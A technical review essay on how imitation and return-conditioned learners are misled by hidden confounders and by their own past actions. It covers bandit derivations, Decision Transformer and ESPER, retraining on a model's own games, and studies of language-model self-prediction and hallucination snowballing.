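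5. If the earlier steps find nothing, compare the model's behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Distribution shift should cause errors mainly in the unfamiliar ones.

The second step needs no expert and can take few runs. At the start of a run, the histories match automatically. In the five-armed bandit, an expert's first pull pays out 55% of the time and an uninformed model's pays out 35% of the time, so about 100 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Matching becomes harder as histories grow longer, and a confounder that matters only late in a run could go undetected.

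The copycat measure of Wen and colleagues can also help distinguish this failure from copycat behavior, because a copycat repeats itself more than the expert does. A perfect clone of the bandit expert that has settled on the wrong arm pulls it 60% of the time, exactly as often as the expert pulls the best one, so its actions are no more predictable than the expert's.

### When self-delusion locks in

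A clone can recover from a false belief if the results of its actions contradict that belief strongly enough. Swamy and colleagues found that small changes in a bandit's settings determined whether the clone recovered, and they considered the effect hard to predict. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows which settings allow recovery.

Suppose the expert pulls the best arm with probability p and each other arm with a smaller probability q. The best arm pays out with probability r > 1/2, and each other arm with probability 1 − r. If a clone becomes almost certain that a wrong arm is the best, it pulls that arm with probability p and each of the others, including the true best arm, with probability q.

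The table shows how a pull changes the logarithm of the odds of the wrong arm against the true best arm:

| Arm pulled | Probability | Change due to the choice | Average change due to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong arm | p | +ln(p/q) | −(2r − 1) × ln(r/(1 − r)) |
| The true best arm | q | −ln(p/q) | −(2r − 1) × ln(r/(1 − r)) |
| Any other arm | 1 − p − q | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the clone's mistake of treating its own choice as an expert's. The last column shows the average effect of a pull's outcome. A pull of the wrong arm pays out with probability 1 − r, which adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds for that arm, and fails with probability r, which subtracts the same amount. Pulling the true best arm has the same average effect, because a payout there counts against the wrong arm.

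Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives the average change per pull:

(p − q) × ln(p/q) − (p + q) × (2r − 1) × ln(r/(1 − r))

If this average change is positive, the false belief tends to grow stronger. With the usual values of p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.75, the change is 0.90 − 0.38 = +0.51, so the error persists. With a noisier expert, p = 0.4 and q = 0.15, the change is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.06, so the clone recovers. A model that treats its actions as interventions drops the first term, which leaves average changes of −0.38 and −0.30, so it recovers in both cases.

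The condition has a simpler form. Dividing by p + q shows that the error persists if

(p − q)/(p + q) × ln(p/q) > (2r − 1) × ln(r/(1 − r))

Both sides are values of the function f(x) = (x − 1)/(x + 1) × ln x. On the left x is p/q, and on the right it is r/(1 − r). Since f increases when x is above 1, the error persists exactly when

p/q > r/(1 − r)

The expert's choice of an arm multiplies the odds in its favour by p/q, and a payout multiplies them by r/(1 − r). A false belief therefore lasts if one choice by the expert is stronger evidence than one payout. This makes a skilled expert more dangerous to clone than a clumsy one:

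| Expert pulls the best arm | Expert pulls each other arm | p/q | Payout rate r above which the clone recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 36 | 97.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 94.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 85.7% |
| 40% | 15% | 2.67 | 72.7% |

Adding more arms makes it harder for the clone to recover. If the expert still pulls the best arm 60% of the time but there are 50 arms, p/q rises to 73.5, and the clone recovers only if the best arm pays out more than 98.7% of the time.

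Missing feedback has a similar effect. Vuorio and colleagues expect strong delusion when a hidden variable always influences the expert but only sometimes influences what happens next. Hiding half of the bandit's results would halve the second term. The noisier expert's clone would then have an average change of 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.09 and would no longer recover.

These averages apply to a clone that is already nearly certain. Some clones find the right arm by luck before they reach that point, and recovery can take a long time. With the noisier expert, a clone with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong arm needs roughly 120 pulls to return to even odds, while a model that treats its actions as interventions needs about 23.

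### Sharp boundaries in the experiments

Swamy and colleagues varied the error rates of the expert's choices and of the feedback after each pull in a five-armed bandit. They ran every setting 100 times, for 2,000 steps each. The model that treated its own pulls as evidence matched the expert at some settings, but at others it kept the arm it tried first and was right only a fifth of the time.

The inequality explains this sudden change. The boundary is at a feedback error of 1/7, or about 14%, if the expert errs 40% of the time, and about 27% if the expert errs 60% of the time. This agrees with the finding that ordinary cloning tolerates more feedback noise when the expert is noisier. Swamy and colleagues explain the finding differently. They argue that a noisy expert's trajectories resemble a random player's and so cover more of what the learner will do.

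The transition is sharp because the runs are long. An average change of 0.05 per pull adds up to 100 over 2,000 pulls, which is enough to turn even odds into near certainty. The exact boundary in the experiment may differ from the calculated one because the learners sometimes pulled an arm other than the one they had chosen, which weakens the false evidence and makes recovery easier.

Vuorio and colleagues found that cloning works only if the expert is noisier than the payouts, and the inequality also makes this condition precise. At a payout rate of 75%, the expert's choices and the payouts are equally strong evidence when the expert pulls the best arm 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.

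A drawback of adding noise is that a perfect imitator of a noisy expert is noisy too. An alternative is to record demonstrators who know less. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) studies this in robotic manipulation and video games, where a clone has to generalise from a few demonstrated tasks to many new ones. It argues from theory and experiments that success depends on how much the demonstrator knew as well as on the number of demonstrations.

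### Why cloning can match online training

Behavioural cloning often works well, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, help to explain why. Earlier theory suggested that a clone's losses could grow with the square of the number of steps, while online methods such as DAgger could keep the growth linear. Foster and colleagues prove a much better guarantee for cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

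J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

J is the average total reward, R the largest possible total, N the number of policies the learner can choose from and n the number of recorded trajectories. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 trajectories and a maximum total reward of 1, the shortfall is less than 0.01 with 95% probability. This holds for trajectories of any length because the formula does not include the number of steps.

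The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. The expert's run and the clone's are identical until the clone first departs from what the expert would do. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether it is measured along the expert's run or the clone's, and a departure lowers the total reward by at most R. The cliff example of Swamy and colleagues is consistent with this, because their learner almost certainly makes a mistake at some point in a long run, even though its error rate per step keeps falling.

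Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method can improve on this guarantee for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Online training can still help in particular tasks, such as one where the learner can visit a state that reveals which of two experts it is imitating, although neither expert ever goes there. In experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, but it did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences made the expert harder to represent.

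Two assumptions exclude hidden knowledge. The first is that the expert's choice depends only on a state that the learner also sees, and the second is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The bandit expert violates both by acting on its knowledge of which arm is best.

The result still fails if the whole visible history counts as the state. With enough records, a clone can learn how likely the expert is to take each action after a given history, but the proof also requires the environment to respond to the clone as it did to the expert. In the one-prize game, a perfect clone opens each box half the time, as the expert did, but without knowing where the prize is, so it sometimes finds frogs, which appear in none of the records.

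### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Much of the recent theory on learners that cannot represent the expert is about limited networks, not hidden knowledge. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that predict the next item of a sequence when no available model fits the data exactly. The trained model's error can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, an efficient method is unlikely to do much better. The paper leaves open how much it could help to have access to the expert.

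*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that access to the expert can make the learner's task simpler. An expert may choose between equally good actions by some complicated rule. A clone has to learn that rule, but a learner that only has to match the expert's reward needs to know just that the actions are equally good. The paper's method, OVI, queries the expert for actions in situations the learner has reached. It assumes a model that can represent the expert's value function, which is the total reward expected after each action if the expert takes over from there. The paper proves that no offline method can achieve the same under this assumption alone.

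In their tests, OVI did better than cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. A larger network could fix the problem of limited size, but a player would still not know which box holds the prize. OVI's guarantee also assumes that the learner sees the state on which the expert acts.

Shao and colleagues address hidden knowledge, and their framework includes the settings of Ortega, Swamy, Vuorio and their colleagues as special cases. But their target policy still treats the learner's own past actions as evidence. In the five-armed bandit, which has no extra noise to cancel, this is the same policy that ordinary cloning learns. It therefore has the same average change of +0.51 per pull, and can settle on the wrong arm even if it is learned perfectly.

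## Whether a model asked to succeed can predict its own later choices

A model trained to imitate records of mixed quality plays about as well as the people who made them. One way to get better play from the same records is to label each trajectory with the reward it earned and train the model to predict actions from both the situation and this label. The user then gives the model the label of a very good trajectory and lets it act. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made this approach popular, and several systems, including *DT-JEPA* (2026), have since built on it. But the label can mislead the model about luck, hidden facts and its own later choices.

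### Asking for a high score

The Decision Transformer reads a trajectory as a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is a situation, a is an action, and R is the total reward from that step to the end. During training, the program can fill in R because the trajectory is already over. When the model acts, nobody knows the future reward, so the user supplies the total they want. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from this target. The model then predicts the next action from the new target, the new situation and the recent history.

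Chen and colleagues illustrate the method by searching for the shortest path through a network of points, where each step earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal. They trained a model only on random walks. When asked to aim for the highest possible return at each point, it produced the shortest paths.

On a standard set of simulated walking robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. A leading offline reinforcement learning method scored 63.9, and ordinary cloning scored 46.4. Cloning only the best-scoring records often did about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that the label helps largely by selecting which records to imitate.

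Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to show what a perfectly trained model of this kind would do:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The first factor is how often the recorded players chose action a. The fraction raises that probability if the return R was more common after a than overall. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula. Every term describes the recorded players, not how the model itself will play after taking a. The formula also leaves out the average reward that follows a.

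### When success was luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a game with one move and three possible actions to show what goes wrong. The safe action always returns 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. One returns 1 half of the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the other never returns exactly 1. The player in the recorded games picks each action a third of the time.

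Now the user asks for a return of 1. Among the recorded games that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the model already has the right probabilities for the records. Its mistake is to expect the gamble to pay off whenever the label promises a return of 1. The label was written after the chance event, so it carries information about that event which nobody has when the model acts.

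Sometimes a different target return solves the problem. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always returns slightly less than 1, and the other rarely returns 1 and otherwise returns 0. A model asked for 1 always takes the risky action, but it always takes the safe one when asked for the slightly smaller return.

In another of their examples, the only targets are winning and losing, and neither makes the model reliably choose the good action. Suppose the good action wins 90% of the time but the recorded players chose it only 10% of the time, while the bad action wins 10% of the time and they chose it 90% of the time. The two actions then account for equal numbers of recorded wins (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked to win therefore picks each action half of the time and wins 50% of its games, whereas always picking the good action would win 90%.

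Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how much randomness such a model can tolerate. If the user asks for a total reward f that the program lowers by each reward received, the model falls short of f by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, α is the share of recorded trajectories that reached f, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If nothing is random after the start, ε is zero and the model reaches exactly the target the user asked for. With ten steps, a target that one trajectory in ten reached, and an unusual result once in a thousand actions, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 1.2 out of a possible 10.

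Even without randomness, the records must contain enough trajectories that reached the target. In one example, the number needed for H steps grows as 10^(H/2), which is ten billion for 20 steps. The model also generally can't join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. Methods that estimate the value of each action step by step, such as Lin and colleagues' method, can join them and don't need a complete successful trajectory in the records.

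### Labels that leave out luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that chance cannot influence. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the trajectories into groups. Training rewards it if the group helps to predict the player's actions, and penalises it if the group helps a second network to predict what the environment does next.
2. The program works out the average return of each group.
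3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the gambling game, each group can consist of the trajectories with the same action. The safe action then has the label 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a model asked for a label of 1 always plays safe.

They prove that a model of this kind reliably achieves a goal if and only if the goal's label gives no information about the environment's next response beyond what the history provides. In most games of chance, a return does not meet this condition.

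Their tests included a version of Connect Four in which a nearly perfect opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who piled pieces there and hoped. They also used a shortened form of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives the best average score each method reached, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
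|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference to the model that used ordinary returns, but it brought ESPER closer to its targets. ESPER still depends on a network that can predict the environment fairly well, and its sorting stage can be sensitive to the training settings.

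### A wanted result as false evidence

Ortega and colleagues had raised a related objection a year earlier, pointing out that choosing a goal is itself an action. The user's wish for success is not evidence about the world, but success in the records depended partly on hidden facts. A model that conditions on the goal therefore treats it as evidence about those facts.

Suppose that half of patients have a mild form of an illness and half a severe form, and that 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover. Of the patients who recovered, 75% had the mild form (0.45 out of 0.60). A model asked for recovery therefore assigns a 75% probability to the mild form before it has seen any test results, and will tend to choose treatments that suit a mild illness.

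The error can occur even in records that are harmless for ordinary training. Suppose a player who doesn't know which of the two boxes holds the prize and which holds the frog opens one at random. An ordinary sequence model trained on such games correctly learns that the player finds the prize half the time. But in every successful game the prize was in the box the player opened, so those games look exactly like those of an expert who knew where the prize was. A model asked to succeed therefore predicts a prize whichever box it opens. The case for learning from records of experiments thus also requires that the model not condition on a result that the hidden facts helped to determine.

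ESPER can avoid this error when the recorded player was uninformed, because it would correctly label both boxes 1/2. If the recorded player was an expert, ESPER would label both boxes 1, because every recorded pick found a prize. Paster and colleagues' theorem assumes that the environment responds to the model as it did to the recorded players, but a hidden confounder violates this assumption.

### Expecting a weaker player to take over

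Even if every fact about a game is visible, the model can still be wrong about who will make the later moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and explain it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart:

- Three diamonds win for certain.
- A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows.
- A diamond in the first round and a heart later always loses.

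The best plan is to play three diamonds. Now train a model on players who choose every card at random. After an opening diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards also happen to be diamonds, which has a chance of 1/4. After an opening heart, the chance is 1/2. The share of winners who opened with a diamond is therefore

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model asked to win opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because the recorded players usually lost after that opening. But when the model does open with a diamond, it plays diamonds in both later rounds, as every recorded winner who opened that way did. Its chance of winning after an opening diamond is therefore 1, not the 1/4 seen in the recorded games, which makes a diamond the best opening.

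Douglas and colleagues expect such models to be too cautious and to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. In records of players with mixed skill levels, a strong opening that beginners also like can be evidence that a beginner is playing.

The error grows quickly with the length of the plan. If the game had ten rounds and the only certain way to win was to play ten diamonds, a random player who opened with a diamond would win once in 512 games. A model asked to win would open with a diamond once in 257 games.

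### Retraining on the model's own games

The remedy is the same as in the padlock experiment: train the model on its own games and their results, then ask it to win again. In the first batch of its own games, every opening diamond leads to a win and half of the opening hearts do. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of opening with a diamond:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
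|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The model's forecasts improve faster than its choices. After one retraining, it correctly predicts that an opening diamond leads to a certain win, because it won every one of its own games that opened that way. A planner that picked the opening with the best forecast would then play perfectly, but a model that conditions on winning chooses each opening in proportion to that opening's share of the wins. Hearts still produce half of the wins, so the model opens with a heart half the time.

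Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy. For a game with a single decision, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)^k

where π₀ is the policy in the original records. Each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their chances of winning. This also corrects the kind of luck in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second example, where the good action is nine times as likely to win. The odds in its favour start at 1 to 9 in the records, become 1 to 1 when the user first asks for a win, and then rise to 9 to 1 and 81 to 1. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last decision. Once the later choices approach the best ones, the chance of winning after each earlier choice settles down, and the same argument applies there.

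The theorem assumes that:

- the game has a fixed starting point and finitely many steps, situations and actions
- the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, with a probability that depends on the last situation and action
- the policy depends only on the current situation, which the model sees in full
- the original players gave every action some chance in every situation
- each retraining reproduces the true probabilities exactly

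The last two matter most in practice. In the ten-round card game, it takes eight rounds of retraining to raise the probability of an opening diamond to one half. If none of the sampled games opened with a diamond, a model that fit them exactly would give that opening zero probability in every later round. The theorem also does not cover hidden facts, which the separate proof behind the padlock experiment addresses.

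They suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these errors. A model that mispredicts its own later choices would be worse at carrying out complicated plans, which could limit the harm it can do.

### Tic-tac-toe

To test the theory, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, each with a marker for the result. They asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, recorded 10,000 of its games, and trained it further on them. They did this twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

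They measured incoherence by how much the model's choices change when it is asked to win, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two sets of probabilities. These are the results when the model moved first:

| Training | Score when asked to win | Score when not asked | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.7125 | 0.5725 | 4.48 |
| After one round on its own games | 0.8225 | 0.7250 | 4.05 |
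| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.7675 | 4.63 |

The score rose, mostly in the first round, but the incoherence fell and then rose above its starting value. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. The shrinking effect of asking for a win fits the theory better. Asking added 0.14 to the score at first but only 0.065 after two rounds, as the model came to play to win without being asked.

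The incoherence measure is not a direct test of whether a model predicts its own later play. In the card game, a model retrained once predicts its later cards perfectly, but its measured incoherence at the opening is 0.059, up slightly from 0.057 before retraining. The measure stays above zero as long as asking for a win still changes the model's choices.

The higher scores may also have another cause. In a list of all possible games, long games far outnumber short ones. Wins on the first player's third move make up only 0.6% of the list, but they occur in about 9.5% of games between random players. If every game on the list counted equally in training, the model's initial predictions would have understated how often a random opponent allows a quick win. Training on its own games would have corrected this, even if the model had learned nothing about its own later moves. Training on random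 play from the start would separate the two explanations.

The model always moved first in the games used for retraining, but its score when it moved second and was asked to win still rose from 0.615 to 0.6825. It therefore learned something more general than a set of good openings.

### Language models that predict their own answers

The card game separates two things that a model must know to predict the result of an action:

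P(win | do(a)) = Σ P(win | a, later moves) × P(later moves | do(a))

The sum is over everything the model might do later. In each term, the first factor describes the world and the second describes the model's own behaviour. In the card game, random players' records give the right value for the first factor but the wrong value for the second. Studies of whether language models can predict their own behaviour are about the second factor.

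Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about themselves. In a typical question, a model sees two versions of a prompt and predicts whether the change would alter its answer. The researchers check the prediction by running the same model several times on each version. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623. Both predicted that adding a misleading statement would not change their answer, but after the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten.

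Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts its own choices. If its answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based on the model's overall tendencies, not the particular question. On the resulting scale, a model that does no better than the rule gets 0, and the upper limit is 1. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

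They then trained three open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, to predict their own behavior. Another language model proposed changes to prompts from about 100 public datasets, and the model in training answered both versions to check whether its answer changed. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct predictions about itself. On average, all three models became better at predicting themselves on test material from four other datasets, and training on one kind of question often improved the answers to others. Supervised training on the same data did not transfer reliably.

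So a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better from examples of that behaviour. But the researchers asked it directly about itself and rewarded accurate answers, whereas a model that retrains on its own games is not asked such questions. Comparing models before and after instruction training comes closer to testing the effect of ordinary further training. The earlier versions, trained mainly to predict text, scored much worse. Zeng and colleagues give this result little weight because those versions often failed to answer in the required format, which counted as a wrong prediction.

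The gains also do not show that a model has special access to its own workings. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself could, although one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one kind of question. This hardly matters for the problem in the card game, because a player choosing an opening needs an accurate forecast of its later moves, and general knowledge of how such players behave would work as well as introspection.

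Most of the questions concern a single answer rather than a plan, but one training task came closer to covering a series of choices. The researchers took conversations in which a model dealt with simulated users and tools, changed something partway through, and let the model continue. The model then had to predict how a judge would score its behaviour by the end, from 1 to 10. Training on this task alone improved two of the three models on the main test and made the third worse.

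In most tasks, the correct answers came from the model as it was before training. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference when they updated these answers during training, because the training changed the model's behaviour only slightly. But in the card game, asking the model to win changes its later play completely, so forecasts based on its old behaviour would be badly out of date.

### A network that switches off its own parts

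*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) studies a different kind of self-prediction. The main experiments used an artificial network of 24 parts. A program switched off each part in turn, then some pairs, and measured how much the output changed. A second model learned from these results to predict the effect of switching off untested pairs.

As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error on untried pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 across 30 versions of the network. In a further experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the right pairs, and the error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correct pairing. The second model had therefore learned what each intervention did, not just the usual size of the effects.

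Tomaszewski also tested whether this knowledge helps with decisions. The program had to choose which of six untried pairs would do the least damage if switched off. Choices were scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Following the model's predictions gave an average score of 0.2614, compared with 0.3826 for choosing at random. But the predictions did not do significantly better than adding up the measured effects of switching off each part alone.

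The title describes the method loosely, because the predictor was a separate set of decision trees, not the network itself. The experiment also avoids the main difficulty of learning from experts, because the pairs to test were chosen at random and the choice of a pair therefore carried no hidden information about its effect. The results support learning from experiments, but they concern parts inside a network, and none of the actions affected the outside world.

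## Evidence from large language models

People usually know more than they write down. Someone who states in print that a painter was born in Lyon has normally checked, so the sentence is good evidence about the painter. If a language model has to name the town without having that information, it picks a likely one, and the guess then appears in its input just as an informed writer's statement would. If the model makes the same mistake as the imitator in the box game, it will treat the guess as evidence about the painter and base later text on it.

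Suppose ten towns are equally likely given the rest of the text, and writers who name a town are right 90% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other nine. A reader who sees "Lyon" should raise the probability that Lyon is correct from 10% to 90%, but a model that has just picked Lyon at random should leave it at 10%.

Ortega and colleagues write out the two calculations for a text of four words. A person supplies the first word, x₁, the model supplies x₂, the person supplies x₃, and the model has to predict x₄. Let θ stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew, felt or intended but did not write down. The two ways of updating on the first three words are:

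P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The lower formula leaves out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the probability that a writer who knew θ would choose the second word. It still uses the second word to interpret the third, because the person wrote the third in response to it. A model trained on human text has learned to predict as if people had written all three words, which corresponds to the upper formula.

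In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu proposes self-delusion as an explanation for hallucination, in which a language model fluently states something false. Researchers often blame exposure bias instead, a form of distribution shift in which small errors in a model's own text lead to text unlike its training data. Self-delusion can arise even from an ordinary sentence such as "She was born in Lyon", which misleads the model only because the model wrote it. Esanu argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias but does not address the confounding. This argument is conceptual, and only experiments can show whether trained models behave this way.

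### Hallucinations that snowball

Early evidence came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions that these models often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of the false claims therefore came from the models supporting an answer they had already given, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

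Self-delusion would cause snowballing, because the model would treat its own answer as that of an informed writer, who usually has reasons for it. A simpler mechanism could also cause it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between words, which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, and this would happen whether the model or someone else had written "Lion King".

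In more recent models, snowballing grows with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checked the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the risk of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one rose from 1.28 to 2.85 times the risk after a supported one. Because some topics are harder than others, the study also made the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the ratio still rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71. Even so, neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, and a model that hasn't learned it will get both wrong. Testing whether one error causes the next requires changing the earlier text while keeping everything else the same.

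### A running total with errors put in

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. Because the prompt contains all the facts and each turn specifies the next step, a model can fail only in carrying out the steps.

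Apart from the two smallest, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model, which has 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy stayed at p on every turn, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake would be p^t. At 99% per turn, this chance would take 69 turns to fall to one half. The models did worse than this partly because their accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. In separate tests they looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, so their difficulty was in keeping track of the total.

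The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share of them was wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 after a history without errors, the drop is due to length, and any further drop after an equally long history with errors is due to the errors.

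Both the length of the history and the errors in it affected accuracy. Larger models handled length better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". They suggest that greater size doesn't prevent it because larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, including a text full of mistakes.

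Thinking models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning. In this task, the accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may push a model to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers each turn afresh. In the traces they inspected, the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

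Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Their old reasoning had to stay in the input, because without it they stopped reasoning altogether.
- Asking models to check the previous total first helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks soon filled up the input. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
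- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. It suits this task, in which the last total and the next word are enough to continue.

It is not entirely clear which errors make up the decline. Under the published definition, a turn is correct if the change from the previous total is right, even if that total was wrong. A model that added the next number correctly to a false total would not be penalised, so the decline would have to come from new mistakes. But the same definition would penalise a thinking model that ignored a false total and worked out the true one from the list. If the researchers instead compared answers with the true total in this test, some of the decline came from models that carried a false total forward.

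Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in real agents by reading annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). They acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs were correct is subjective.

An error in a thinking model's current reasoning can still mislead it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took problems that models had solved step by step, altered one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%.

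### A counter that follows its own last value

In a follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026), Serval directly tested whether a model carries a false value forward. Qwen3 8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, writing a line for each that included a count of the records so far. Without added text, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the way the model handled individual records hardly changed.

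In a further experiment, Serval left out the irrelevant text and, at about step 100, added 10 to the count in one of the model's own past lines. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The records were still in its input, so it could in principle have recounted them. When each new message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

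The reminder also worked when the irrelevant block appeared before every record. Without a reminder, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It never failed when an exact reminder followed each block, but it failed in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that could be analysed, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

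The model thus relied on its own earlier output until an outside observation contradicted it, as a deluded imitator would. But relying on the last line is also a sensible way to keep a count, and the model had been instructed to do so. Serval does not establish whether the model treated the last number as authoritative, followed a rule of adding one, or continued a visible pattern. The test also covers only one small family of models, and counting up by one is much easier than keeping a running sum.

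### False belief or careless text

A model that makes more mistakes after seeing mistakes may simply be predicting that a text with some mistakes will contain more. Suppose that careful writers get one total in a hundred wrong and careless writers get half of them wrong. A single wrong total then multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by 50, so anyone predicting the rest of the text should expect more mistakes. The formula of Ortega and colleagues covers this case by treating carelessness as one more hidden fact about the writer. But imitating a careless writer makes a model worse at everything, whereas taking a guess for knowledge makes it confident of one particular falsehood.

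Some results are hard to explain by false belief. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the input of 11 models. Performance fell by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks, and the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. This still happened when the model received feedback or had itself verified that the old attempt was wrong, so a model can repeat the form of an error it has correctly identified. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) inserted a "Yes" or "No" as the model's earlier answer to a simple question, such as whether chess is a game, and measured a shift in its answer to a different question. The earlier answer is no evidence about the later one, so this looks more like continuing a pattern than drawing a false conclusion.

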